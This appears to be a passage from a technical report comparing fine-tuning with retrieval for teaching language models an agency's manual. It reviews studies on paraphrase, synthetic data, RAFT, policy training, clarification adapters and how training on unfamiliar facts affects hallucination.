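The experiment was a limited test of fine-tuning, though. Wu and colleagues used the vendors' default settings for everything except the number of passes over the data, and asked for short answers on the news questions, which left little room for reasoning. They tried several training formats but did not train on many paraphrases of each fact. The models performed best when learning 50 to 150 facts, and a single chapter of a manual could easily contain more. The models are also two years old now, and the later experiments with longer reasoning described in the previous section suggest that newer models can make better use of what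 they learn in training.

### Why one wording is not enough

The loss function helps explain the gap. If only one training sentence mentions the 10-day wait, the model can lower its loss by associating the number with that sentence's wording. It doesn't have to associate the number with missed interviews in general, so it may not produce the number when a clerk words the question differently.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. A model that saw every biography in a single wording could reproduce the text but failed most questions about the people in it, even after training on questions about other people. Models that saw several wordings of each biography, with the sentences in different orders, answered most of the questions. Varied text makes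 it easier for a model to associate a fact with the person, because the person's name is what the versions have in common.

Repeating a sentence in training is a poor substitute for rewording it. Wu and colleagues trained their models on identical questions for up to 30 passes and got near-perfect recall but weak transfer. Ovadia and colleagues found that adding paraphrases helped, although their models still trailed retrieval by a wide margin.

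Varied wording does not cure the reversal curse, the difficulty behind the earlier example of Form 88. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li found that models which could state a fact about a named person almost never managed to name the person when given the fact. A legal officer would run into the same problem if Parliament abolished 10-day notice periods and she asked the model which clauses contain one. She needs it to go from the number to the clause, but it has learned the reverse. A keyword search for "10 days" would work better.

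Allen-Zhu and Li also found that their models did poorly on simple comparisons unless the models wrote out the relevant facts first, both in training and when answering. An agency could likewise train its model to state the waiting period and the definition of "days" before calculating a deadline. It could also add reversed sentences to the training data, which go from the number to the clause. But someone would have to anticipate which reversals and combinations staff will need.

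### An attempt with 94 policy documents

*Six Failed Runs*, an undated web page from the University of Toronto's dentistry faculty, describes an attempt to train 94 policy PDFs into a self-contained model. After the first run, the model sounded professional but made up email addresses, form names and policies. More training examples made its errors more convincing but no less frequent. The team then repaired its document parser, which had been leaving stray HTML in the training data, and wrote 164 careful question-and-answer pairs. The model did well on practice questions but still failed with real users.

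The sixth run used 2,198 pairs and a longer, deeper round of training. The model scored 10 out of 10 on the practice test. Users then found that it cited nonexistent documents and attributed the wrong content to real document numbers. It also claimed not to know things the team had trained it on.

This anecdote fits the laboratory results. A 10-question practice test is weak evidence of how well a model learned 94 documents, and 164 pairs come to fewer than two questions per document. Even 2,198 pairs come to only about 23 per document, too few to cover most of the rules in several wordings. The faculty doesn't name the model or report an error rate from real use, so we can't tell from its experience how much data would have been enough.

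Its statistics need more caution. The faculty credits 87.5 per cent accuracy for retrieval and 50.4 per cent for fine-tuning to a published Microsoft study, then claims that its own accuracy "jumped from 50.4% to 87.5% overnight" when it switched to retrieval. Ovadia and colleagues reported the same two scores for Mistral on questions about current events, so the faculty appears to have presented a published result as its own gain. It also describes 50.4 per cent as barely better than a coin flip, but guessing on those four-option questions would have scored 25 per cent. It treats the 37 per cent in *FineTuneBench* as a ceiling, but that figure was an average that included a model scoring 98 per cent on reworded news.

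The faculty attributed the failures to too few exposures in training. It said a model needs 100 to 1,000 exposures to a fact to learn it, while its own model had about 15 per fact. It credits this range to Allen-Zhu and Li, but they used 100 and 1,000 exposures to measure how much knowledge a model could hold in total, not the minimum needed to learn a particular fact. They found a capacity of about one bit per weight after 100 exposures to each fact and about two after 1,000. GPT-4o mini, a much larger model that had already been through extensive training, answered reworded questions well after at most 30 passes.

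The capacity figures are encouraging for an agency if they apply to larger models. Even at 16 bits per token, a high estimate, the 10 million tokens of POMS come to 160 million bits, or 2 per cent of what a model with 8 billion weights could hold at one bit each. Much of that capacity already holds other knowledge, but the size of the manual is still unlikely to be the main obstacle, and the form of the training text probably matters more.

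### Rewriting the manual before training

If a model needs to see each fact in many wordings, an agency can have another model write them. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method for doing this at scale. Software asks a language model to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to write new passages about how selected items relate. Given a benefits manual, the software might select "missed interview" and "hospital admission", and the model would write a passage on what happens to the 10-day wait when the claimant is in hospital. If the software processes the chapters on both topics together, the training text will contain the connection, which a search for "missed interview" would not find.

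The researchers started with long articles totalling 1.3 million tokens, about the same as the hypothetical 2,000-page manual in the previous section. They used GPT-4 to turn these into 455 million tokens of new text, 350 times as much, then trained Llama 3 8B on it by continued pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same procedure, specifies two passes over the synthetic text, mixed with general text of the kind used in the original training. Engineers call this mixing replay and use it to limit damage to what the model has already learned.

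Accuracy on closed-book questions about the articles rose log-linearly with the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy had not levelled off at 455 million tokens, but each equal gain required more additional text than the last. On this pattern, going from 228 million tokens to 455 million adds about as much accuracy as going from 20 million to 40 million.

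Expanding POMS 350-fold would produce 3.5 billion tokens of text. Generating it would cost $14,000 at an assumed $4 per million output tokens, about what the agency would pay for one day of putting a 2,000-page manual in every prompt. Checking the text would be much harder. The model writing it may drop an exception, and no legal department can proofread that much. The agency could check samples or have software compare each passage with its source, but some errors would still end up in the trained model.

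*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that existing methods of training on synthetic text bring diminishing returns and still score below retrieval, even with more text or a stronger model to write it. Combining synthetic documents with synthetic questions and answers worked better, because the two kinds of text improve a model in different ways as their quantity grows. The researchers also made the documents more varied with a technique they call focal rewriting. Their trained models still benefited from retrieval, which supports using both methods, at least where an agency can afford both.

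### Teaching a model to search its memory

A model may have stored a passage and still fail to recall it when it needs it to answer a question. Xu, Pang and colleagues argue in *RING* (August 2026) that this is the main weakness of knowledge training. Their system trains the model to search its own weights.

The method starts by copying part of each layer of the network. The original part keeps the model's general abilities, the copy learns the new documents through continued pretraining, and a small router chooses between them for each token. Next, the model learns to answer a question by first writing out the relevant passage from memory, then answering from that passage. Asked about the missed interview, it would reproduce clause 12.4 before giving the number of days. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model when the recalled passage matches the real one and when the answer is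 correct.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on about 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025 and on their English translations. The Qwen3 base models predate that news. GPT-5 wrote 10,000 test questions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the English version.

| | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 6.75 | 7.26 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 21.37 | 22.70 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.92 | 28.78 |
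| RING | 35.08 | 41.19 |
| Retrieval, best single passage | 33.83 | 31.80 |
| Retrieval with reranking, three passages | 39.51 | 38.26 |

Plain fine-tuning improved the 8B model, but only to 21 to 27 per cent, well below retrieval. RING closed most of the gap at 8B and beat retrieval at 14B in English, though retrieval with reranking still scored higher in Chinese at both sizes. Oddly, every retrieval score in the table is lower for the larger model. This makes RING look better by comparison at 14B, although its 41.19 per cent would also have beaten the best retrieval score at 8B.

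The design avoids a problem in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models may have benefited from training on questions about the same events. RING's training questions were about other documents, and the tested documents appeared in training only as text. Its gain over the original model is therefore better evidence that training can put usable facts into the weights. Recall practice contributed a good deal to that gain, since the 8B model scored 28.41 per cent without reinforcement learning, hardly more than full fine-tuning.

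RING was also faster. The 8B model began its response in 0.40 seconds, compared with 4.05 for retrieval with reranking. A clerk would probably accept a four-second wait, so speed matters more for a busy public service or for an agent that consults its rules many times in each case.

Accuracy is the greater concern for an agency, and the best system in the table was wrong more than half the time. Both methods might score higher on a manual, which is smaller than the large collection of unrelated news used in the test and has a consistent vocabulary. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a passage written from memory can paraphrase or distort the original. They designed their system for relatively stable collections and recommend combining it with external verification where users need strict citation or legal traceability.

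### Training on rules with conditions

News questions test whether a model knows a fact, but a manual also tells staff what to do. Liu and colleagues come closest to that problem. They wrote software that generates artificial policies along with databases, tools and user requests. To fulfil a request, an agent must look up records, calculate several values by the policy's rules and submit them. The agent succeeds only if every action is correct.

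The researchers could set how deeply the rules nest their conditions. A rule with one level might tell a clerk to deny the claim if the claimant missed the interview. With three levels, the outcome could also depend on whether the claimant gave a reason and whether that reason was good cause. Deeper nesting reduced success even for models that had the full policy in the prompt. With five tasks in the policy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 75 per cent at one level to 35 at two and 6 at three.

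To train the rules into a model, Liu and colleagues first have the model itself read the policy and sort its statements into four types, which they illustrate from an airline's rules:

- A factual statement only has to be remembered, such as that refunds take 5 to 7 business days.
- A behavioural rule governs conduct in general, such as getting an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking.
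- A simple conditional rule depends on one check, such as allowing cancellation only if no part of the trip has been flown.
- A complex conditional rule has several branches, such as a baggage allowance that varies with both membership level and cabin class.

The model then generates different training text for each type. All four types get paraphrases and question-answer pairs, which are enough for facts. For each behavioural rule, the model also writes about 1,000 examples of an agent following it. For each conditional rule, it writes 5,000 simulated cases, working out the correct result for particular customers and bookings. A policy with five tasks and five calculated values per task can produce 125,000 such cases, far more than the 23 questions per document in Toronto's last run.

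The model first goes through continued pretraining on all of this material, then supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 to 30,000 complete worked cases, each with the reasoning and the correct actions. A short identifier replaces the policy in the prompt, so the model can tell which policy to recall. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies with five tasks. "Worked cases" means supervised fine-tuning alone, and "full method" means both stages.

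| | Qwen2.5, 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | Qwen3, 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 7 | 4 | 1 | 82 | 62 | 53 |
| 1,000 worked cases | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Full method, 1,000 | 57 | 43 | 36 | 44 | 27 | 16 |
| 30,000 worked cases | 98 | 59 | 52 | 78 | 42 | 36 |
| Full method, 30,000 | 99 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 57 | 47 |

Both models have 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 could hardly use the policy when it was in the prompt, but after training with the full method and 30,000 worked cases, it succeeded 85 per cent of the time on rules with three levels. Training on worked cases alone got it to 52 per cent. The generated policy text evidently taught it something about the rules that the worked cases did not.

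The headline gain of "up to 41%" compares the full method with a weaker way of training. With 1,000 worked cases and one level of nesting, Qwen3's success rate rose from 3 per cent under the weaker training to 44 per cent under the full method. The same model succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the policy in its prompt. Even with 30,000 worked cases, the full method scored slightly below the prompt at every depth in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model has more existing ability for fine-tuning to disturb. When they let Qwen3 write the reasoning in its own worked cases, its score on the hardest rules rose to 58 per cent, above the 53 per cent it achieved with the policy in the prompt.

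Wang, Liu and colleagues report even larger gains on decision rules about images, up to 79 percentage points over putting the policy in the prompt. They added reinforcement learning in which the model produced some answers with the policy available and others without it. But their base model had only 7 billion parameters, and it scored 13 per cent on rules six layers deep with the text policy in its prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90 per cent on the same rules with them in its prompt. An agency that can use a strong model may therefore get much of the benefit without training.

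Liu and colleagues' method also shortened the model's input by up to 97.3 per cent on the artificial policies with the most complex rules, where the policy made up nearly all of the prompt. On τ-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents, it shortened the input by 34.8 per cent. The success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks rose from 26.96 per cent with the policy in the prompt to 28.70 per cent after training, which corresponds to 33 successes instead of 31 in a single run of 115 tasks.

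The artificial policies leave out much of what makes a manual difficult. Their tasks have names like "Task-Type-1", and a typical rule requires counting the values above 50 in a short list. Every condition has a definite answer, with no terms like "good cause" that require judgment. No bulletin conflicts with a clause, and no statute overrides both. Each request contains everything the agent needs to begin, whereas a claimant often has to supply missing facts over several conversations. The results are therefore most relevant to the parts of a manual that resemble a formula, such as a benefit calculation with fixed rates and thresholds.

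Automatic sorting is also easier on artificial text. On the τ-bench policies, it identified every complex conditional rule but missed 40 per cent of the factual statements and 45 per cent of the behavioural rules. A missed rule gets no training text of its own, and the agency might not notice the omission until a case depended on it. It is also uncertain how well the method scales. Training one model on four policies together worked about as well as training on them separately, but Liu and colleagues expect the computing required to make much larger numbers difficult.

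They also tested models on a policy that had partly changed since training, with the change stated in the prompt, as might happen after the bulletin of 1 July. On the hardest rules, untrained Qwen3 with the policy in its prompt succeeded in 53 per cent of cases. Qwen3 trained with the full method succeeded in at most 25 per cent, and Qwen3 trained on worked cases alone never succeeded.

The trained model was worse at explaining the policy than the same model with the policy in its prompt. Liu and colleagues asked about the policy's contents, such as how to calculate a particular value, and had another model grade the answers out of 100. Qwen3 scored 76 with the policy in the prompt. After the full training method, it scored 59 with 1,000 worked cases and only 13 with 30,000, although the larger number of cases raised its success rate on the tasks from 16 to 47 per cent. This matters to an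 agency because a clerk who asks how long to wait after a missed interview needs the model to state the rule.

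## The case for training the skill and retrieving the rule

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the training that made Qwen3 better at carrying out a policy also made it worse at stating the policy. That would be acceptable to an agency if the model never had to state a rule from memory. The agency would train the model to do the work, including choosing a tone, knowing when to ask for more information and reading clauses with exceptions, and would have it retrieve the text of the rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that engineers fine-tune the model to use retrieved text well, which means citing it, admitting uncertainty and ignoring irrelevant passages.

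### Telling a skill from a fact

For each example it might train on, an agency can ask whether the bulletin of 1 July would make the answer wrong. It would for "The wait is 10 days", so that number is a fact and belongs in the index. Counting the days correctly from a given date, checking whether the claimant's excuse amounts to good cause, and explaining a denial in plain language are skills, because the bulletin doesn't make them wrong.

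Some behaviour looks like a skill but depends on a fact. A model might learn to ask for the interview date whenever a clerk mentions a missed interview. If the agency later counts the wait from the date of a reminder letter, the model will keep asking for the wrong date. The skill that stays useful when rules change is reading the retrieved clause, working out what it requires and asking for whatever the clerk has not supplied. A checklist for each procedure might also work.

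Knowing which chapter governs a case is harder to classify as a skill or a rule, because it comes with experience but applies to only one manual. When a claimant is in hospital, an experienced caseworker knows to turn to chapter 20 of the invented manual, which suspends deadlines. That knowledge goes out of date if the agency repeals the suspension. The habit of looking for definitions, exceptions and suspensions before working out a deadline carries over to any manual, so an agency could train the model in that habit and use retrieval to find the relevant chapter.

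The agency could also train the search. An embedding model trained on past cases might learn to place questions about missed interviews near the text on hospital stays. The weights would then hold that connection, but the rule would still come from the index, where a repealed rule would no longer appear. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) trained the embedding model and the answering model separately, together and in two phases. Every arrangement improved answers about equally, but the amounts of computation differed significantly. The best choice depends partly on whether the training data marks the passage that each question needs. To mark those passages, caseworkers might have to go through old files and record which sections they used.

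### Tone

Tone seems an easy case for training, since a house style changes slowly and nobody needs to cite it. The Central Bank of the Republic of Türkiye tried both methods for drafting replies to emails sent to the team that supports its public data service. One system retrieved the team's past replies to similar questions and gave them to Gemma 3 as examples. The other was Gemma 3 fine-tuned with LoRA on past emails and replies, without retrieval. Experts from the team rated the drafts from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them.

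Retrieval scored 3.47 for truthfulness, and the trained model scored 3.28. Retrieval also led on style, 4.07 to 3.93, although the bank had expected training to do better on institutional voice. The margins are small, and the bank reports no significance tests. The style result makes sense because the retrieved passages were replies in the bank's own voice, which the model could imitate.

The bank still recommends a hybrid, with LoRA for tone and retrieval for facts, but it did not test one. Based on its figures, an agency that wants a consistent tone might first try retrieving a few good letters along with the rule. It would have to choose the letters carefully, since an old one may state an outdated waiting period.

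### Deciding when to ask

There is better evidence for training a model to decide when a question needs clarifying. For example, if a conversation has mentioned two forms and the clerk asks when "the form" is due, the question is ambiguous. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes small LoRA adapters trained at IBM for this one task. The adapter runs on the conversation before the search, and again on the conversation and retrieved documents before the system answers. Each time, it outputs either "CLEAR" or a question for the user.

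The researchers built 3,892 conversations about Wikipedia topics, cloud software, finance and government. The last question was ambiguous in 1,071 of them and clear in 2,000. In the other 821, it looked ambiguous, but the earlier conversation made its meaning clear. For example, a user asks about the hours of "this division" after saying she works in the Northeast division. The table shows the percentage of the 383 test conversations in which each model made the right decision.

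| | Ambiguous | Plainly clear | Only looks ambiguous | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B with adapter | 91.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| Granite 4.1 3B, instructions only | 26.9 | 88.0 | 55.7 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 48.1 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions only | 93.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 73.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, by far the strongest model in the table, caught nearly all the ambiguous questions but also asked for clarification in over half the cases that only looked ambiguous, which a clerk would soon find tiresome. Deceptive examples like these were essential to the training. When He and colleagues removed them from the training data of an adapter for an older 3B model, the adapter's accuracy on such cases fell from 87.3 to 35.4 per cent.

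With the full training set, that older adapter scored 92.6 per cent on conversations about banking and 90.2 per cent on telecommunications, neither of which was in its training data. A skill should transfer to new subjects in this way, whereas a memorised waiting period would be useless outside its own manual. The adapter also works as a separate check, so an agency can add it without retraining the model that reads the clauses.

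The adapter may have partly learned the dataset's own convention about when to ask for clarification. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 of the test conversations and disagreed on four, all from the 20 that only looked ambiguous. On such cases, the adapter matched the official labels 96.2 per cent of the time, more often than the two researchers matched each other. An agency would need to settle its own convention and label examples to match. The dataset also covers only one kind of gap, where the user could mean several things. The experiment did not test clear questions that lack a necessary fact, such as when a clerk asks for a deadline without giving the interview date.

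### Practising with the documents open

Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, or RAFT, trains a model to read what a search returns. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, compare it to studying for an open-book exam by practising with the book. Applied to the missed interview, the method would work as follows:

1. Software pairs a question with the document that answers it, which Zhang and colleagues call the golden document. For "How long do I wait after a missed interview?", that is clause 12.4.
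2. It adds distractors, documents that do not help, such as clauses on overpayments or missed medical examinations. Zhang and colleagues used four for each question.
3. A stronger model, in their case GPT-4, writes an answer that quotes the golden document word for word, reasons from the quotation and ends with "10 days".
4. In a share of the examples, the software replaces the golden document with another distractor but keeps the same answer.
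5. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning on all the examples.

The loss is the usual one, except that the documents now come before the answer. With $q$ for the question, $d^*$ for the golden document, $d_1$ to $d_4$ for the distractors, $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer, an example from step 3 contributes

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r, a \mid q, d^*, d_1, \dots, d_4)$$

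Zhang and colleagues included step 4 to make the model memorise some answers. The best results came from keeping the golden document in 40 to 100 per cent of the examples, depending on the dataset. An agency should be wary of this step, because it trains the model to answer "10 days" when clause 12.4 is missing, and the model may keep giving that answer after 1 July. The agency could keep the examples but change the answer to say that the passages do not give the waiting period.

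Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on medical research questions (PubMed), multi-hop Wikipedia questions (HotpotQA) and three sets of requests for programming commands. In the table, "fine-tuned" means trained on questions and answers without documents. Scores are percentages.

| | PubMed | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with retrieval | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
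| Fine-tuned | 59.7 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Fine-tuned, plus retrieval | 71.6 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
| RAFT | 73.30 | 35.28 | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 71.60 | 41.5 | 29.08 | 60.21 | 65.59 |

Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model lowered its score on four of the five sets. The model had been trained to answer without documents, and adding them seems to have interfered. RAFT avoided this problem, but not all of its gain over plain Llama 2 came from using documents better. Zhang and colleagues attribute Llama 2's poor scores largely to answers in the wrong style, which almost any fine-tuning would correct. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow, RAFT did no better than a fine-tuned model with no documents. GPT-3.5 beat RAFT on HotpotQA without any fine-tuning, so a stronger model could sometimes serve an agency better than RAFT.

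Later researchers adapted the recipe. *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) applied it to technical manuals, generating one question from each chunk and mixing in general documents to keep the model from becoming too narrow. *Finetune-RAG* (2025) trained a model to ignore made-up passages placed beside correct ones, and its accuracy, as graded by GPT-4o, rose from 76.97 to 98.18 per cent. A superseded clause is probably harder to reject than a made-up one, because it is a genuine part of the manual. *SimCRAFT* (2026) comes closest to an agency's problem. It trains a model to plan several steps of satellite-image analysis from retrieved operating procedures, and adds irrelevant passages and altered parameters to the training examples.

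### A system that does both

The admissions office of Russia's Higher School of Economics receives more than 2,000 enquiries a day during its admissions campaign. *Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Virabyan, 2026) describes a system that drafts replies for the office's staff. Virabyan used DeepSeek R1 to turn the university's regulations, web pages and published answers into about 8,000 question-and-answer pairs, then fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on them with LoRA. The original documents went into a search index. Virabyan compared four versions of the system on 210 past enquiries. "Precise data" means details such as dates and web addresses.

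| | Facts recalled (%) | Precise data recalled (%) | Staff satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 22.3 | 25.6 | 3.2 |
| Retrieval | 75.1 | 91.4 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.7 | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| Both | 92.7 | 88.3 | 8.9 |

The combination recalled far more facts than retrieval alone, and staff liked it best. It scored 3 points lower on precise data, the category that would include the 10 days in clause 12.4. On 210 enquiries, that drop could be chance. It could also come from the training pairs, which were drawn from the same documents as the index and probably included dates. A model that has memorised a deadline may sometimes use it instead of the one in the retrieved passage. Virabyan suggests training on broad, stable knowledge and leaving dates and addresses to retrieval, but the experiment did not separate the two.

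Staff also scored the fine-tuned model higher than retrieval, although it recalled barely half as much of the precise data. An agency that judged a pilot by how much its clerks liked the drafts could choose the system that gets more deadlines wrong.

### When training makes retrieval worse

Adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered scores more in other experiments, including the early comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, where all three models did worse. Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?*, trained Llama 2 and a Mistral model on 200, 500 or 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, then gave them five retrieved passages with each new question. The untrained versions almost always scored higher. In the worst case, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 4.38 to 3.14 out of 5, and its completeness from 4.55 to 2.35. Another language model graded the answers and may have marked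 the trained models down for copying the short answers common in such datasets. Short answers would still be a problem for a clerk who needs the exception as well as the rule.

A test with a larger model had a better result. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on 14 past papers from the US exam in engineering fundamentals for nuclear reactor operators, which has a pass mark of 80 per cent. With retrieval from engineering handbooks, the original model scored at most 64.56 per cent overall and passed no paper. After supervised fine-tuning on 3,577 practice questions with worked reasoning, it scored 75.61 per cent without retrieval. With retrieval, the fine-tuned model scored 79.77 per cent and passed eight papers. The exam leaves out emergency procedures and rules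 specific to one plant, so the result is better evidence about general engineering knowledge than about following a manual.

Hwang and colleagues also tried RAFT, which scored 77.47 per cent and passed five papers. The gap of 16 questions out of 697 could be luck, though it appeared for both reactor types and both ways of splitting the handbooks. They suspect a flaw in their training data. The model that wrote the worked reasoning was given passages from one search method, while the training examples contained passages from another. Training may therefore have taught Gemma to assert things that its passages did not contain. An agency can avoid this by having the answers written from exactly the passages that the trained model will be given. It should also tune its search again after training, because splitting by section worked better for the original Gemma and fixed-length chunks worked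 better for the trained versions.

Training a model on well-matched passages may still not teach it to read them. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Goyal and colleagues, training on many answers that a model already knows makes it rely more on memory and tend to ignore the text in its prompt. If clause 12.4 reads "10 days" in every training example, the model can bring its loss on the number close to zero by memorizing it, so training does not push it to use the clause.

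*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* addresses this by including training passages that contradict what the model remembers. An agency could use software to vary the number of days in the clause, with 7, 10, 14 and 21 appearing equally often and the correct answer changing to match. A model that ignores the clause can then do no better than give each number a probability of 25 per cent, for a loss of $-\ln 0.25$, or about 1.39, on every example. The model can bring the loss near zero only by reading the clause. The agency would have to keep these altered clauses out of the search index.

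General instruction tuning can also weaken a model's use of the text it is given. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction-tuning datasets depended on text supplied by the user. Marking those examples in the training data improved the models' performance on tasks that require such text. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared models from three families before and after instruction tuning. The tuned models were much more likely to reject a terse false statement that conflicted with their memory. When the same kind of claim came in a coherent passage, both versions accepted it in 88 to 100 per cent of cases.

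A model trained on the old rule can treat a correct bulletin as an error. If the bulletin contains only "in clause 12.4, for 10 substitute 14", the model may still use 10. The agency could reduce that risk by putting the full amended clause in the prompt.

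## Whether training on unfamiliar facts makes a model invent more

Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning can make a model invent facts as well as repeat outdated ones. Suppose a model has no information, before fine-tuning, on how long staff wait after a missed interview. Each training example that ends in "10 days" rewards it for stating a number anyway. After thousands of similar examples, it may state a plausible number whenever a question calls for one, even about clauses that weren't in its training data.

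By 2023 several AI researchers, including John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg, had proposed versions of this conjecture. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested it in a controlled experiment, and later researchers have borrowed much of their method.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not yet been through instruction tuning. The researchers used closed-book questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?", each with one short answer. To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, they put every question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples chosen at random. For each prompt they recorded one greedy answer, which the model forms by taking the most probable token at every step, and 16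 answers sampled with some randomness. That gave 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the questions into four categories:

- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer is right with all ten prompts.
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer is right with some of the prompts.
- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer is never right, but at least one sampled answer is.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is right.

Of the questions, 24 per cent were HighlyKnown, 23 per cent MaybeKnown, 17 per cent WeaklyKnown and 36 per cent Unknown. One Unknown question was where Benedict is located. The correct answer was Hubbard County, and the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

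Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 examples each and varied the share of Unknown examples from none to all. No person or place appeared in both the training and test questions. They trained for 50 passes, by which time the model answered every training example correctly. They also recorded its test accuracy at the early stopping point, when its score on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes.

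The more Unknown examples a training set contained, the lower the model's test accuracy, and longer training widened the gap. Because the training sets were all the same size, each added Unknown example replaced a known one, so the model might have done worse because it had fewer useful examples. To check this, the researchers removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 passes through the data, models trained with the Unknown examples were less accurate than those trained on the smaller sets without them.

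The difference arises because the model learns Unknown examples slowly. At early stopping, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The harm came later, as the model learned the remaining Unknown examples.

### How much harm

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the results after every pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

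Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

If a training set is half known and half Unknown, a model at early stopping might have learned 90 per cent of the known examples and 10 per cent of the Unknown ones, or 45 and 5 per cent of the whole set. The formula then predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or 39.8 per cent. Once the model has learned every example, the formula predicts 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4 per cent, a loss of 3.4 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a training set fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent. The predicted loss is roughly right, although both predicted accuracies are 2 to 3 points too low.

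Training on a single category produced larger differences. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones alone.

| Trained only on | All, early stopping | All, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, early stopping | HighlyKnown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
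| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

About a third of the test questions were Unknown, so no model could be expected to score much above 67 per cent. A model trained only on Unknown facts scored 37.5 per cent at early stopping and 25.8 per cent after 50 passes. More worryingly, it got 44 per cent of the HighlyKnown questions wrong (last column), although before fine-tuning it had answered them correctly with every prompt.

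The harm also spread to seven kinds of question, such as who founded a company, that the researchers had left out of training. The formula for these had coefficients of +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Learning unfamiliar locations therefore made the model slightly worse at naming founders. Similarly, training on one chapter of a manual might affect answers about another.

### Forgetting or guessing

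Gekhman and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model used to answer the question correctly. They use accuracy as a proxy for this and defend it well. The training set and the test have no subjects in common, so no model can learn the answers to Unknown test questions from training. Any gap in accuracy between two models must therefore come from facts that the original model knew. However, accuracy does not show whether a model has lost a fact or has become more likely to guess. The difference matters to an agency because retrieval can supply a lost fact, but a model that is prone to guessing does damage whenever the search finds nothing.

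Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed both problems in very small models (44 million parameters) trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. They measured overconfidence through the loss. In the earlier example of four equally common waiting periods, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 1.39. If it gives 85 per cent to "14" and 5 per cent to each of the others, its average loss rises to 2.29, because it is usually confident and wrong.

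The small models' predictions started out close to the even spread. As soon as the models began to learn facts about particular people, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people they had never seen. They were still less confident about these people than about the ones they had seen, so their confidence gave some indication of whether a person was familiar.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. In the PaLM experiment, the damage came late. The more severe result here may partly reflect how small and specialised the models were. The training used raw biographies, which suggests that an agency would have the same problem if it chose continued pretraining instead of training on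 questions and answers.

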